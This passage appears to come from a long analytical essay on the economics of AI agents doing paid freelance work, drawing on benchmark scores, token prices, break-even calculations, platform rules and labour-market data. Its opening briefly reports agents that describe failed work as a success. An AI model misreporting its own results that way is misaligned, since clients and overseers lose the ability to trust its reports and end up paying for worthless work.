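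A test of two agents on one very hard task can't show how often this happens in ordinary work, and Owen and Bye don't know how much of it was deliberate. Whether it was deliberate matters little to a client, because an agent that describes failed work as a success will either lose the client's trust or, if the client doesn't find out, get paid for something worthless.

A separate reviewing agent, like the critic in the Remote Labor Index, removes the bias of an agent judging its own work, but it can't make up for skills that both agents lack.

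### Knowing which jobs to refuse

An agent that can't check its finished work might still do well if it could predict which jobs it will complete. The repeated runs in APEX-Agents show how valuable this would be. GPT-5.2 attempted each task eight times in January:

| Result over eight attempts | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Passed every time | 11.0% |
| Passed at least once, but not every time | 29.0% |
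| Never passed | 60.0% |

The agent passed 23.0% of all attempts. If it had refused the 60% of tasks that it never passed, the same successes would have come from the other 40%, and its pass rate would have been 23/40, or 57.5%. The only new skill it would have needed is recognizing which tasks it couldn't pass. The 57.5% is an upper limit on the pass rate it could reach by turning down only hopeless jobs, because the table sorts the tasks using results that an agent wouldn't have when deciding whether to bid.

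An agent could check its work by doing a job several times and sending the result only if the answers match. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model on version 1.1, passing 56.3% of the tasks in all four runs. But repeated attempts multiply the cost, and they don't help when the agent makes the same mistake every time. They are also less useful for a design or a report, where two good versions may look different.

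Researchers could directly test whether agents can judge their chances of success by asking them to predict the outcome of each task beforehand, then comparing the predictions with the results. The scores from these benchmarks don't include that comparison. An agent might also judge its chances from its record on similar jobs, but it would have to bear the cost of the failures in that record.

### When 65% of the work earns nothing

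All three tests include a partial-credit score, which can be much higher than the share of tasks the agent completed in full.

| Test | Model | Partial-credit score | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents, January 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 39.5% | 24.0% |
| Agents' Last Exam, June 2026, easiest group | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 64.7% | 38.1% |
| Agents' Last Exam, June 2026, hardest group | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 11.2% | 0% |
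| Agents' Last Exam v1.1, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 77.4% | 45.9% |
| Epoch Automation Reports, October 2026 | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 65% | None to Epoch's standard |

Partial credit helps developers see progress before an agent can finish any job. But a client who rejects a deliverable usually pays nothing for the parts that were right. An agent that meets 65% of the criteria on every $100 job earns $0. If it did 65% of the jobs perfectly and failed the rest completely, it would have the same partial-credit score but earn an average of $65 per job before fees. The acceptance rate in the profit formula should therefore be the share of acceptable deliverables, not the partial-credit score.

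A counterargument is that clients often ask for changes before they reject work. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have "rejected or revised" such work from a person, so it is unclear how much of it was close to acceptable. The November scores on Agents' Last Exam suggest that agents' failed work could be a starting point for revisions. Gemini 4 Carbon's full passes account for 45.9 of its 77.4 points, so the other 54.1% of tasks contributed 31.5 points, an average score of 58% on work that didn't pass.

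Suppose clients sent back half of those failed deliverables for changes, and the agent fixed half of those. The acceptance rate would rise from 45.9% to about 59% (45.9 + 54.1 × 0.5 × 0.5). Both rates are hypothetical, and the real ones would depend on what had gone wrong. A client can easily see that a chart is cluttered and ask for a simpler one, but would have to look through the experiment's runs to discover that Astra's key finding came from a token limit. If an agent has misunderstood the task, as Opus 4.7 often did in Agents' Last Exam, it may have to redo the whole job.

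Revisions also take the client's time. A client who asks for changes has to check the work at least twice, which would lower the price the agent can charge by more than the single review did in the GDPval example.

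## Setting earnings against running costs

An agent that supports itself has to pay for every attempt, including those that clients reject. Most of the money goes to tokens or rented hardware. Benchmark developers rarely publish what their agents spent, so cost estimates often have to start from a spending cap or from costs measured on a similar test.

### Token prices and the cache

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An optional fast mode doubles both prices. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) compares the standard prices with those of other models. The last two rows below follow from Franzen's statement that Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra and twice as much as Meta's Muse Wonder.

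| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $0.25 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | Not given | $50 |
| Muse Wonder | $4 | Not given | $20 |

Cached input to Fable 5.2 costs one-fortieth of the normal price. This greatly lowers the cost of running agents, because most of their input is repeated history. At Fable 5.2's prices, the chemistry campaign in *La Agente Óptima* would cost about $8: $1.11 for cached input, $4.94 for the rest of the input and $2.02 for output. Without a cache, it would cost about $51.

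Anthropic charges extra to cache text, at $10 per million tokens for five minutes or $16 for an hour. In the chemistry example, the five-minute rate would add about $1.20. If an agent waits half an hour for a video to render, the five-minute cache may expire, and Anthropic would then charge for the whole history again.

### What a task or an hour costs

The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a finished job, because models differ in how many tokens they use. Franzen reports costs from Anthropic's tests on FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether maintainers would merge an AI-written change. Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task at its High effort setting. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token for uncached input and output, but averaged $12.82 per task at its Max setting for nearly the same score.

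Spending more to run an agent doesn't always improve its results. *Claude Fable 5.2* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at the Xhigh setting, for $14.19 per task, but only 45.7% at Max, which cost about three times as much, at $44.70 per task.

Hourly figures need more care because they can leave out much of the cost. Latent.Space, a newsletter for AI engineers that had early access to GPT-6 Astra, puts the model's cost at under $6 an hour. The model wrote 33 tokens a second, or about 119,000 an hour, at no more than $50 per million. That estimate covers only output tokens. In the chemistry campaign, output would make up only a quarter of the bill at Fable 5.2's prices, and at the same ratio, an hour of Astra would cost about $24. An agent that starts several copies of itself to work in parallel would cost even more.

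### Do longer tasks cost more per hour?

An hour of an agent's running time is also different from an hour of the human work it replaces. Clients pay for the human work replaced, so if an agent's cost per hour of that work rose with the length of the job, long jobs would be less profitable than short ones, or unprofitable.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord looked for this pattern in a chart from METR. The chart shows how a model's time horizon, the length of software task at which it succeeds half the time, grows as METR lets it spend more on tokens. Ord divided the spending by the time horizon to get an hourly cost that can be compared with a person's pay.

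Every model has a level of spending at which this hourly cost is lowest, which Ord calls its sweet spot. Beyond that point, time horizon grows more slowly than spending. The sweet spots ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs were much higher near the limits of the models' abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full time horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 per attempt. Since half of those attempts fail, each success would cost $1,050, while the engineer would charge $180.

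Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord sees as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. Ord notes that the chart covers only a few models, and that METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from an older, more expensive one, so the true costs could be several times lower.

Critics replied in 2026 that Ord's method exaggerates costs. METR's chart applies the same spending limit to every task. That limit has to be high enough to cover tasks much longer than a model's time horizon, because the horizon depends partly on the model's successes at those tasks. Ord's calculation then divides the limit by the horizon, which is a bit like dividing the price of a four-hour job by an hour and a half.

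When the critics used the cost of individual runs instead, successful attempts by leading models near the time horizon cost about 3% of the human price, with no upward trend. Including failed attempts made a large difference only for a few older reasoning models. The individual runs are better evidence for a freelancing agent, because its costs depend on the tokens it uses on a job, not the most it might have used.

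The disagreement affects how often clients must accept an agent's work for it to break even. With a 10% platform fee and no bidding costs, an agent that spends 3% of the job's price on each attempt breaks even at an acceptance rate of 3.3%. An agent that spends as much as the engineer would charge needs a rate of 111%, which is impossible. The human price also varies. Projects in the Remote Labor Index paid about $22 an hour, and at that rate even an agent that spends $13 an hour on tokens would need a 66% acceptance rate.

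### Renting hardware for an open-weight model

In *Kimi K3 vs Fable 5*, Bartak (2026) cites the 19 days when Fable 5 was unavailable as a practical reason to consider running an open-weight model on rented hardware. An agent that could use only Fable 5 would have earned nothing during that time but would still have owed any rent.

Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Bartak recommends considering, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If the operator compresses the model to half a byte per parameter, the parameters fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. Sixteen GPUs with 141 gigabytes each would hold them and leave room for the text being processed. Rental prices vary, but at $3 an hour for each GPU, the hardware would cost $48 an hour, or $1,152 a day, whether or not the agent had any work.

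A cheaper option in between is to buy access to an open-weight model by the token. Bartak puts Kimi K3's per-token price at 70% less than Fable 5's. Anybody may host an open-weight model, so an agent that loses access through one company can try another. The agent would need only an ordinary small server for its scaffold, which might cost $5 a day (also an assumption).

### The 2025 Remote Labor Index results

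Manus, the best agent in the original Remote Labor Index, attempted 240 projects and completed work worth $1,720, or $7.17 per attempt. This calculation and those that follow assume a 10% fee, which leaves $6.45 per attempt. An agent with these results makes money only if its average attempt costs less than that.

If Manus had spent the full $30 that Scale Labs allowed per project, it would have lost about $23.50 per attempt. At the average cost of $2.34 that Mazeika and colleagues report, it would have made a profit of $4.11 per attempt, or nearly $990 over the whole benchmark. That average covers all the agents, though, and Manus may have cost more than the others.

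The same calculation can be done for every agent in the 2025 test, using the $2.34 average for each.

| Agent | Earned per attempt, after fee | Profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | $6.45 | $4.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $4.80 | $2.46 |
| GPT-5 | $4.43 | $2.09 |
| Grok 4 | $3.22 | $0.88 |
| ChatGPT agent | $1.95 | −$0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.79 | −$1.55 |

So Manus could in theory have covered its token costs while failing 97.5% of its projects. But this assumes it could find 240 clients and fail 234 of them without paying refunds or damaging its reputation. If it had also spent $9 on bids for each job it won, as in the invented example that introduced the formula, it would have lost about $4.90 per job.

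### July 2026: higher scores and much higher budgets

The July 2026 agents completed more projects, but the Center for AI Safety also let them spend more, up to $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. If bidding costs nothing, the break-even acceptance rate is the cost of an attempt divided by the job's price after the fee. An attempt that uses the full $50 on a job at the benchmark's average price of $632.60 has a break-even rate of 50/(632.60 × 0.9), or 8.8%.

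| Cost of an attempt | $632.60 job (average) | $200 job (median) |
|---|---|---|
| $2.34 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| $30 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| $50 | 8.8% | 27.8% |
| $150 | 26.3% | 83.3% |

All three agents would have lost money if they had spent their full budgets, even on jobs at the average price. Their automation rates were 6.25% for GPT-5.5, 8.33% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. Opus 4.8 would have nearly broken even, losing about $2.50 per attempt, while Fable 5 would have lost $60 because its budget was larger.

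These are worst cases, since a cap is an upper limit. A proper calculation would use actual spending, which the Center for AI Safety hasn't published. In 2025, the average attempt cost about 8% of its cap. At the same share in 2026, an attempt would cost about $4 with either of the first two models and $12 with Fable 5, and all three would make money on both the average and the median job. But the true share was probably higher, because spending on the newer agents also covers a critic and repeated revisions.

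The caps may not cover the GPU that each agent could use for up to 24 hours, since the Center for AI Safety attributes Fable 5's larger cap to its higher token price. If they don't, a full day of GPU use would add $48 to the running costs, assuming a rate of $2 an hour.

Scores for newer models have also come out since July. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives the Remote Labor Index scores that Anthropic published in November: 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out the Remote Labor Index result among Anthropic's charts as "a large and important gain". Profits can't be calculated from these scores without the cost of each attempt, but the scores do limit how much an agent could spend without losing money.

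| Model | Automation rate | Break-even spending on a $632.60 job | On a $200 job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $36 | $11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $47 | $15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $90 | $28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | $118 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | $121 | $38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $235 | $74 |

Fable 5.2 would net about $85 per attempt on average-priced jobs even if it spent $150 on each attempt. On $200 jobs, it would have to spend less than $74 per attempt to make a profit. Fable 5.2 also costs less per token than Fable 5.1, so the same work should cost less, unless its higher score comes from using more tokens.

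### Which price to use

The average and median job prices give very different answers, so it matters which better represents an agent's income. An agent that takes every job earns the average price per success only if the jobs it completes are worth as much, on average, as the jobs it fails. The evidence is mixed. The jobs Manus completed were worth only $287 on average. But in July, success rates didn't fall as projects got longer, and Mazeika and colleagues found a strong correlation between length and price (0.785 on logarithmic scales).

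If Fable 5's successes had paid $287 on average, it could have spent only $41 per attempt without losing money, not $90. The developers could resolve this uncertainty by publishing the dollars earned by the newer models, as they did for the 2025 models.

Even if the average is right, an agent with little money may go bankrupt before it completes one of the few high-paying projects that raise the average. Suppose Fable 5 spends $75 per attempt, half its cap. Ten attempts would cost $750, and the chance that all ten are rejected is 0.842¹⁰, or 18%. For an agent with a 60% acceptance rate, that chance is about 1 in 10,000. Two agents can therefore have the same average profit but need very different amounts of money to start with.

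### Coding jobs leave a much wider margin

The calculation for Manus also works for SWE-Lancer's results. In July 2025, o3 with web browsing earned $76,250 on 198 coding tasks, or $385 per attempt. After a 10% fee, an attempt could cost up to $347 before the agent lost money. By this measure, o3 earned 54 times as much per attempt as Manus.

Most of that difference comes from the acceptance rate. o3 passed 55% of its tasks and Manus completed 2.5% of its projects, a ratio of 22. The average successful job paid about $700 for o3 and $287 for Manus, a ratio of 2.4. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 54.

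OpenAI hasn't published the cost of the SWE-Lancer attempts. FrontierCode's costs can serve as an estimate if the tasks take a similar amount of work, which is plausible because both benchmarks involve changing large existing codebases. SWE-Lancer's tasks also involve running an app in a browser, which could make them more expensive. The table shows the break-even acceptance rate at three task prices: $50, the lowest according to OpenAI; $250, the lowest according to Expensify; and $700, the average for the tasks o3 completed successfully.

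| Fable 5.2's effort and cost per attempt | $50 job | $250 job | $700 job |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, $6.72 | 14.9% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| Xhigh, $14.19 | 31.5% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Max, $44.70 | 99.3% | 19.9% | 7.1% |

GPT-5.3-Codex passed 81.4% of the coding tasks in February 2026. On another benchmark, METR found that human reviewers would reject half of the work that passes the tests. If the same were true here, the model's acceptance rate would be about 41%, still above break-even in every case but one. At $14.19 per attempt, an agent accepted at that rate would make about $78 on a $250 job and $244 on a $700 job. These figures combine one model's success rate with another's costs, but moderate errors in either wouldn't erase the profit.

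Coding tasks cost little to run partly because code is text. An agent that fixes a bug can read the code and run a test, while an agent that makes a 3D animation has to render frames, take screenshots and look at them again after every change. Passing the test is also a fairly reliable sign that the bug is fixed. In the Remote Labor Index, the agent uses a critic to check its work, which adds to the cost and is less reliable than a test.

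The coding margin also has to cover the proposals that Expensify's freelancers write to win a job. If each proposal cost as much as an attempt, $14.19, an agent that makes $244 per job won would break even by winning one job for every 17 proposals. On $250 jobs, it would have to win about one for every five or six proposals.

### What an agent gains by choosing its jobs

The calculations so far assume that the agent attempts whatever it is given. If it instead finds $200 jobs on which clients accept 60% of its work, and each attempt costs $20, its average profit is 0.6 × $200 × 0.9 − $20, or $88 per job. At Fable 5's acceptance rate of 15.8%, the average profit on the same jobs would be $8.44.

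The next example, also invented, shows where the gain comes from. An agent has access to 100 such jobs and would complete 15.8% of them on average. It would complete 60% of the 20 jobs that suit it and less than 5% of the other 80.

| Jobs attempted | Accepted, on average | Spending | Income after fee | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 suitable jobs | 12 | $400 | $2,160 | $1,760 |
| The 80 others | 3.8 | $1,600 | $684 | −$916 |
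| All 100 | 15.8 | $2,000 | $2,844 | $844 |

The agent would more than double its profit by refusing the 80 unsuitable jobs, and would do only a fifth of the work. It has to refuse them before it starts, because rejecting a bad deliverable afterwards doesn't recover the cost of the tokens.

A job's price is easier to judge in advance than its difficulty. If the acceptance rate is the same for all jobs, an agent should refuse any that pays less than C/(a × (1 − f)), which is the break-even formula solved for price. If Fable 5 spends its full $150, this minimum is $1,055. Mazeika and colleagues describe the benchmark's prices as roughly log-normal, meaning that most are low and a few are very high. In a log-normal distribution with the benchmark's average and median, about one project in seven would pay more than $1,055, and those projects would account for two-thirds of the money. Fable 5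 would make about $290 per attempt on them but lose $60 per attempt on the full set.

This assumes that the agent is as good at expensive projects as at cheap ones. The flat relationship between length and success in July supports that assumption only weakly. An agent that takes one job in seven also needs to find seven jobs for every one it takes.

An agent can also adjust its spending to the job. A $150 budget for a $100 project can't pay off, because the agent would receive only $90 after the fee. On FrontierCode, moving Fable 5.2 from High to Xhigh adds $7.47 to the cost of a task. If it also raises the acceptance rate by about four points, which is a guess based on the published scores, the change is worthwhile only on jobs that pay more than about $210.

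### How many jobs pay for a server

At $88 a job, an agent would need to win 14 jobs every day, including weekends, to cover the assumed rent of $1,152 a day for hardware that can run Kimi K3. Clients would accept its work on eight or nine of them.

This calculation assumes that the $20 per attempt is spent on tools and other services. If it were all spent on tokens, an agent running its own model would avoid that cost, so each job would bring in $108 and eleven jobs a day would be enough.

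Both figures rely on an acceptance rate that an open-weight model may not reach. If Kimi K3's acceptance rate matched its 17.7% score on FrontierCode 2.0, it would need 37 jobs a day without the $20 cost and 98 with it.

Buying tokens makes much more sense than renting GPUs for an agent with little work. At $20 per attempt, renting is cheaper only above 57 attempts a day. An agent that buys its tokens and pays $5 a day for a small server could cover the server's rent for more than two weeks with one $88 job. Until an agent has a large and steady supply of work, its main reason to rent GPUs is to keep control of the model, and that control is expensive. A smaller open-weight model would need less hardware but would probably also complete fewer jobs.

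### Which input matters most

The largest uncertainty for the Remote Labor Index is how much the agents spend. The table starts from Fable 5 with an acceptance rate of 15.8%, a job price of $632.60, a fee of 10% and an assumed cost of $75 per attempt, half its cap. Fable 5 makes a profit of $15 per attempt on those four figures. Each row changes only one of the four.

| Input | Unfavourable value and result | Favourable value and result |
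|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $150: −$60 | $12: +$78 |
| Price of successful jobs | $287: −$34 | $632.60: +$15 |
| Acceptance rate | 12%: −$7 | 21%: +$45 |
| Platform fee | 20%: +$5 | 0%: +$25 |

The cost ranges from the full cap down to the share of it that agents used in 2025. The low and high acceptance rates show roughly how far chance alone could shift the result with 240 projects. A better model can raise the acceptance rate by much more than that. With Fable 5.2's 41.3% and the same $75 per attempt, the profit would be $160, so an operator choosing between models should compare acceptance rates first, then what each model spends to reach them.

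For coding jobs, none of these inputs is likely to turn the profit into a loss on its own. At a price of $700 and a cost of $14.19 per attempt, the profit would disappear if the acceptance rate fell from 41% to 2.3%, or if the cost rose to about $258. A low chance of winning jobs is a greater risk, because an agent that has to write 50 proposals to win one job would spend about $710 to make $244.

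## Winning clients and getting paid

The benchmarks give the agent a job, but on a real platform it needs an account before it can bid for one.

### Accounts, bots and AI agents

Under Upwork's terms as of September 2025, each person can have only one account, users must be at least 18, and they may have to verify their identity and location. An agent therefore needs a human account holder. According to Upwork's review of its safety work, the company added more reCAPTCHA checks in 2025 to keep bots out, both at sign-in and during steps such as phone verification.

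Upwork's *Use bots and other automation properly* broadly defines bots to include any script, program, browser extension or outside service that automatically sends requests to the site, collects data, or acts faster or more often than a person could. Anyone who wants to automate part of their work must apply for an API key, a credential that lets software connect to the site directly. Even with a key, users may not send proposals in bulk or scrape data. Unapproved automation leads to a warning, a temporary restriction or a permanent block, which would end the income of an agent that depends on one account.

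On 30 June 2026, Upwork began letting users connect outside AI agents to their accounts through a limited beta programme, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms.

| Action | What the beta terms require |
|---|---|
| Search for jobs, view profiles | No confirmation |
| Submit a proposal, send a message | A label disclosing that an AI agent wrote the text |
| Sign a contract, move money | The user must log in and authorise it on Upwork |

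ConductAtlas's descriptions differ on the middle row. Its change record states that the user must confirm each proposal or message before it goes out, but according to the summary in its *Upwork Privacy Policy*, the agent doesn't need confirmation for each one. In both descriptions, the user is responsible for everything the agent does.

These terms do not allow an agent to sign its own contracts and withdraw its own earnings. The agent's owner could still approve the contracts and leave the work to the agent, but an owner who is liable for bad work has a strong reason to check it.

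Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do very small tasks for pay, is stricter about the work itself. In its *Acceptable Use Policy*, the site describes itself as a marketplace for human judgment and objects to bots that answer the tasks. A new agent also couldn't join, because the site closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to its *Participation Agreement*.

### From proposal to payment

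Upwork clients either post a job and choose among proposals, or search profiles and invite someone. According to *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), a client can see a freelancer's description, skills, education, past jobs, portfolio, ratings, badges and hourly rate before hiring. A new agent would have no ratings or past jobs to show.

An AI agent could write a good proposal, but other bidders can too. Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global ToS* describes Uma, Upwork's AI assistant, which drafts proposals for freelancers and, for clients, reviews proposals and conducts instant interviews. Siddiq and Zhang cite *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) for the finding that customised cover letters lose some of their advantage when AI makes them easy to write.

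An agent earns less by working fast on hourly contracts, which make up 39% of the contracts in Siddiq and Zhang's data. An agent that billed $22 an hour and finished the Remote Labor Index's median project in half an hour would earn $11 for work that took a professional 11.5 hours. Hourly pay is also not always guaranteed. Comparably's *Upwork FAQs*, which reproduces Upwork's help text, says the client needs a verified billing method and the freelancer has to log the hours in Upwork's desktop app while visibly working on the contract.

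An agent would do better with the other 61% of contracts, which have a fixed price. If the client refuses to release the payment for a completed milestone, the freelancer can file a dispute, but that takes somebody's time, which may be worth more than the payment on a $50 job.

In the third quarter of 2026, Upwork (2026) reported revenue of $186 million on $914 million of work sold, or about 20%. This is a rough upper limit for the fee on a freelancer's earnings, which should be lower because the revenue also includes other charges, such as memberships. The 10% assumed in the earlier break-even calculations is plausible.

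### How often freelancers get hired

The freelancers in Siddiq and Zhang's study won an average of 2.17 contracts per quarter, and in 52% of quarters they won none. All of them had won at least one contract in 2022, so they had a track record that a new agent would lack.

At the $88 profit per job in the previous section's example, the average of 2.17 jobs a quarter would bring in $191. A small server at $5 a day costs about $455 a quarter. Covering the rent on hardware for a large open-weight model would take the profit from more than 1,200 jobs a quarter. The comparison is crude, because some contracts are long and the average includes people who had stopped looking for work. A busy account would earn much more than the average, but an owner limited to one account can't add to that income by opening others.

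Competition is also increasing. In Upwork's (2026) survey of 2,400 skilled US knowledge workers, the share who freelance rose from 28% to 38% in a year. The number of jobs on Upwork fell 19.1% in the first half of 2026, according to data from the research firm Vollna cited in Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). The same article reports that generative AI projects on the platform Freelancer received 1.88 times as many bids as ordinary projects. If every bidder had the same chance, a freelancer with a 10% chance of winning an ordinary project would have a 5.3% chance of winning a generative AI project.

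### How bad reviews make the next job harder to win

When a contract ends, the client can leave a score and a comment for later clients to read. A rejected job can therefore reduce an agent's future earnings, on top of the money spent on tokens, by lowering w, the chance that its next bid wins.

The table extends the invented example that introduced the profit formula. A job pays $90 after the fee, an attempt costs $9, a bid costs 90 cents, and one bid in ten wins at first. Each accepted job then raises the chance of winning a bid by a tenth of its current level, and each rejected job lowers it by a tenth.

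| Acceptance rate | Jobs done | Chance that a bid wins | Bidding cost per job won | Profit per job won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 10.0% | $9.00 | $9.00 |
| 30% | 10 | 6.4% | $14.14 | $3.86 |
| 30% | 20 | 4.1% | $22.21 | −$4.21 |
| 60% | 0 | 10.0% | $9.00 | $36.00 |
| 60% | 10 | 11.6% | $7.74 | $37.26 |
| 60% | 20 | 13.5% | $6.66 | $38.34 |

At first, the better agent makes $27 more per job because clients accept an extra 30% of its $90 jobs. After 20 jobs, it makes about $43 more, and all of the extra $16 comes from reviews. The weaker agent started with a profit and now loses money, although its work hasn't gotten worse. With these numbers, an agent needs an acceptance rate of about 52.5% to keep its chance of winning jobs steady. Most Remote Labor Index scores are far below that.

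Nobody seems to have measured how strongly reviews affect an AI agent's bids. Siddiq and Zhang cite research on human freelancers which found that clients first try cheaper workers with weaker reputations, then move to better-rated ones after a bad result. If clients react to the AI label the same way, other agents could also lose work when one agent fails.

### Falling demand for the easiest work

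Siddiq and Zhang studied how demand for freelance work changed after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Each freelancer's AI exposure score is the share of tasks in their type of work that a language model could help someone do in half the time or less without a loss of quality. Photography scores 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80. They then compared how contract numbers changed in more and less exposed work.

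After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed categories fell by 7.0% relative to unexposed work. In the last year of the data, the gap was 9.6%. The study leaves out people who closed their accounts before March 2026, so it could understate the decline.

To find out what predicts who gets hired, the researchers also trained a model to predict each freelancer's contracts from four groups of information: how freelancers describe themselves, their credentials, their reputation and their hourly rate. They then divided each prediction among the four groups. In the most exposed work, the contributions of the first three fell by a total of 7.8%, while that of the hourly rate rose by 1.1%. The fall is partly automatic, because the four contributions must add up to predicted demand, which was falling. The rise is more informative because it went against that trend.

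A more direct test compared groups of freelancers. In the most exposed work, freelancers with strong profiles had a lead in contracts over those with weak ones, but it shrank by 10.3% in the final year, relative to unexposed work. The lead of expensive freelancers over cheap ones shrank by 7.9%. *UCLA Anderson Review*, the business school's magazine, describes the second figure as a 7.9% increase in contracts for cheaper workers, but the paper measures only the gap. These changes should help a newcomer who charges little, though only slightly. They don't show that prices fell, because the researchers only had each freelancer's hourly rate as of March 2026.

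*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and Upwork, compares what people do in ChatGPT with what clients post on Upwork. Content writing makes up 14.5% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations but only 1.3% of Upwork posts. Between early 2023 and early 2025, content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. Many clients seem to have stopped hiring for writing, which had looked like an obvious source of income for an agent.

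The pattern does not hold for 20 of the 63 kinds of work. The other 43 either had relatively heavy ChatGPT use and lost share on Upwork, or had light use and gained share. Within coding, web development's share of all posts fell by about two percentage points between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while mobile development's rose by slightly more. ChatGPT conversations may also be a poor measure of AI use in coding, since many programmers use separate coding agents.

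Demand has fallen most for small jobs. Huxiu reports that Upwork's management acknowledged on its first-quarter 2026 earnings call that AI was hurting client activity on contracts of $500 or less. In the first half of 2026, entry-level jobs fell by 29.3%, from 106,485 to 75,268. Fiverr, a competing platform, lost 21.9% of its active buyers in a year, while the number of customers for projects over $1,000 grew by 13%.

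When Upwork announced its own agent benchmark, it said that simple jobs under $500 make up less than 6% of the value of work sold on its platform. That share would be up to $55 million in the third quarter of 2026, far more than one agent needs. The difficulty for agents is that clients are leaving this part of the market.

### When clients can run the agent themselves

Benchmark prices were set when clients needed a person to do the work. Once an agent can do it, a client can run the same agent and keep the difference between the original price and the cost of running the agent. Autoflation measures this saving.

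A client who keeps trying until the agent succeeds pays C/a on average, the cost of an attempt divided by the acceptance rate. The client has to check the work in either case, so the most they should pay a seller is:

Highest price = C/a + V

Here V is what the client would pay to avoid running the agent. The seller has costs that the client doesn't, namely the platform's fee f and the bidding cost of landing a job, B/w. Rearranging the break-even formula gives the lowest price at which the seller covers its costs:

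Lowest price = (C + B/w) / (a × (1 − f))

In the previous section's coding example, each attempt cost $14.19 and 41% of attempts were accepted. A client running the agent directly could therefore get an acceptable fix for about $35, whereas the average job that o3 completed in SWE-Lancer had paid $700. A seller who pays a 10% fee and spends $9 on bidding for each job attempted would need to charge $63 per accepted fix to break even. The seller can stay in business only if clients would pay at least $28 extra to avoid running the agent themselves.

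If V is zero, the seller loses money on every job, no matter how good the model is, because the client can use the same model without paying the fee or writing proposals. A seller with a better scaffold would have lower costs or a higher acceptance rate than its clients, but only until those clients could get the same scaffold.

Prices could fall much less for cheap visual work than for coding, where the low costs that made the work look so profitable also leave more room for price cuts. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, so at the same assumed $75 per attempt, an acceptable deliverable costs about $182, only 9% less than the median job price of $200.

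There is less evidence on actual prices than on demand. Huxiu reports that the number of generative AI and creative contracts on Upwork rose by 90% in the year to early 2026, while average revenue per contract fell by 13%. Revenue from basic AI tasks fell by 28%. Both declines fit the argument, but they could also reflect a change in the mix of jobs. None of these studies tracks the price of the same job over time. Even data that did so could miss part of the effect, because a client who runs an agent directly never posts the job, so the platform doesn't record the lower price.

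### What clients still pay for

The main reply is that clients pay for more than execution. Someone has to work out what the client needs, check the result and take responsibility if it is wrong. All of this belongs in V, which could be large for a complicated or risky job.

Chin and colleagues counted a job post as AI-related if it asked for AI skills, required AI tools or involved improving AI output. Fixed-price budgets for these posts were 52% higher than for other posts in the same category and month. Freelancers hired by the hour for AI-related work also worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days, although the posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Clients are therefore buying larger projects rather than paying much more per hour. The higher budgets are for freelancers who work with AI, so they don't show what clients would pay an agent.

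Huxiu also cites Upwork research in which jobs to repair or finish AI-generated work rose by 70% in a year. One marketing consultant featured by Upwork, who had more than 20 years of experience, used AI to go from about four clients to eight. He cut the weekly hours for each from ten to five and charged some new clients 20% more. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* calls AI substitution real but "limited and transitional". Upwork earns money when clients hire people, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

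The reply is less reassuring for an unsupervised agent than for a freelancer who uses AI, because agents in Epoch AI's tests lacked the skills to interpret vague requests and recognise bad work. An agent with a few hundred dollars also couldn't pay for a serious mistake, so its owner would have to take on any responsibility the client is paying for.

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Upwork's own benchmark, tested whether human help improves agents' work. Experts chose 322 simple fixed-price jobs that clients had already paid for, 90% of them with budgets between $10 and $200. An experienced freelancer wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job, and the agent had to meet all the critical and important ones. When it failed, a freelancer explained what was wrong and the agent could try again.

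| Model | Completed alone | After one round of feedback | Failed jobs fixed on retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

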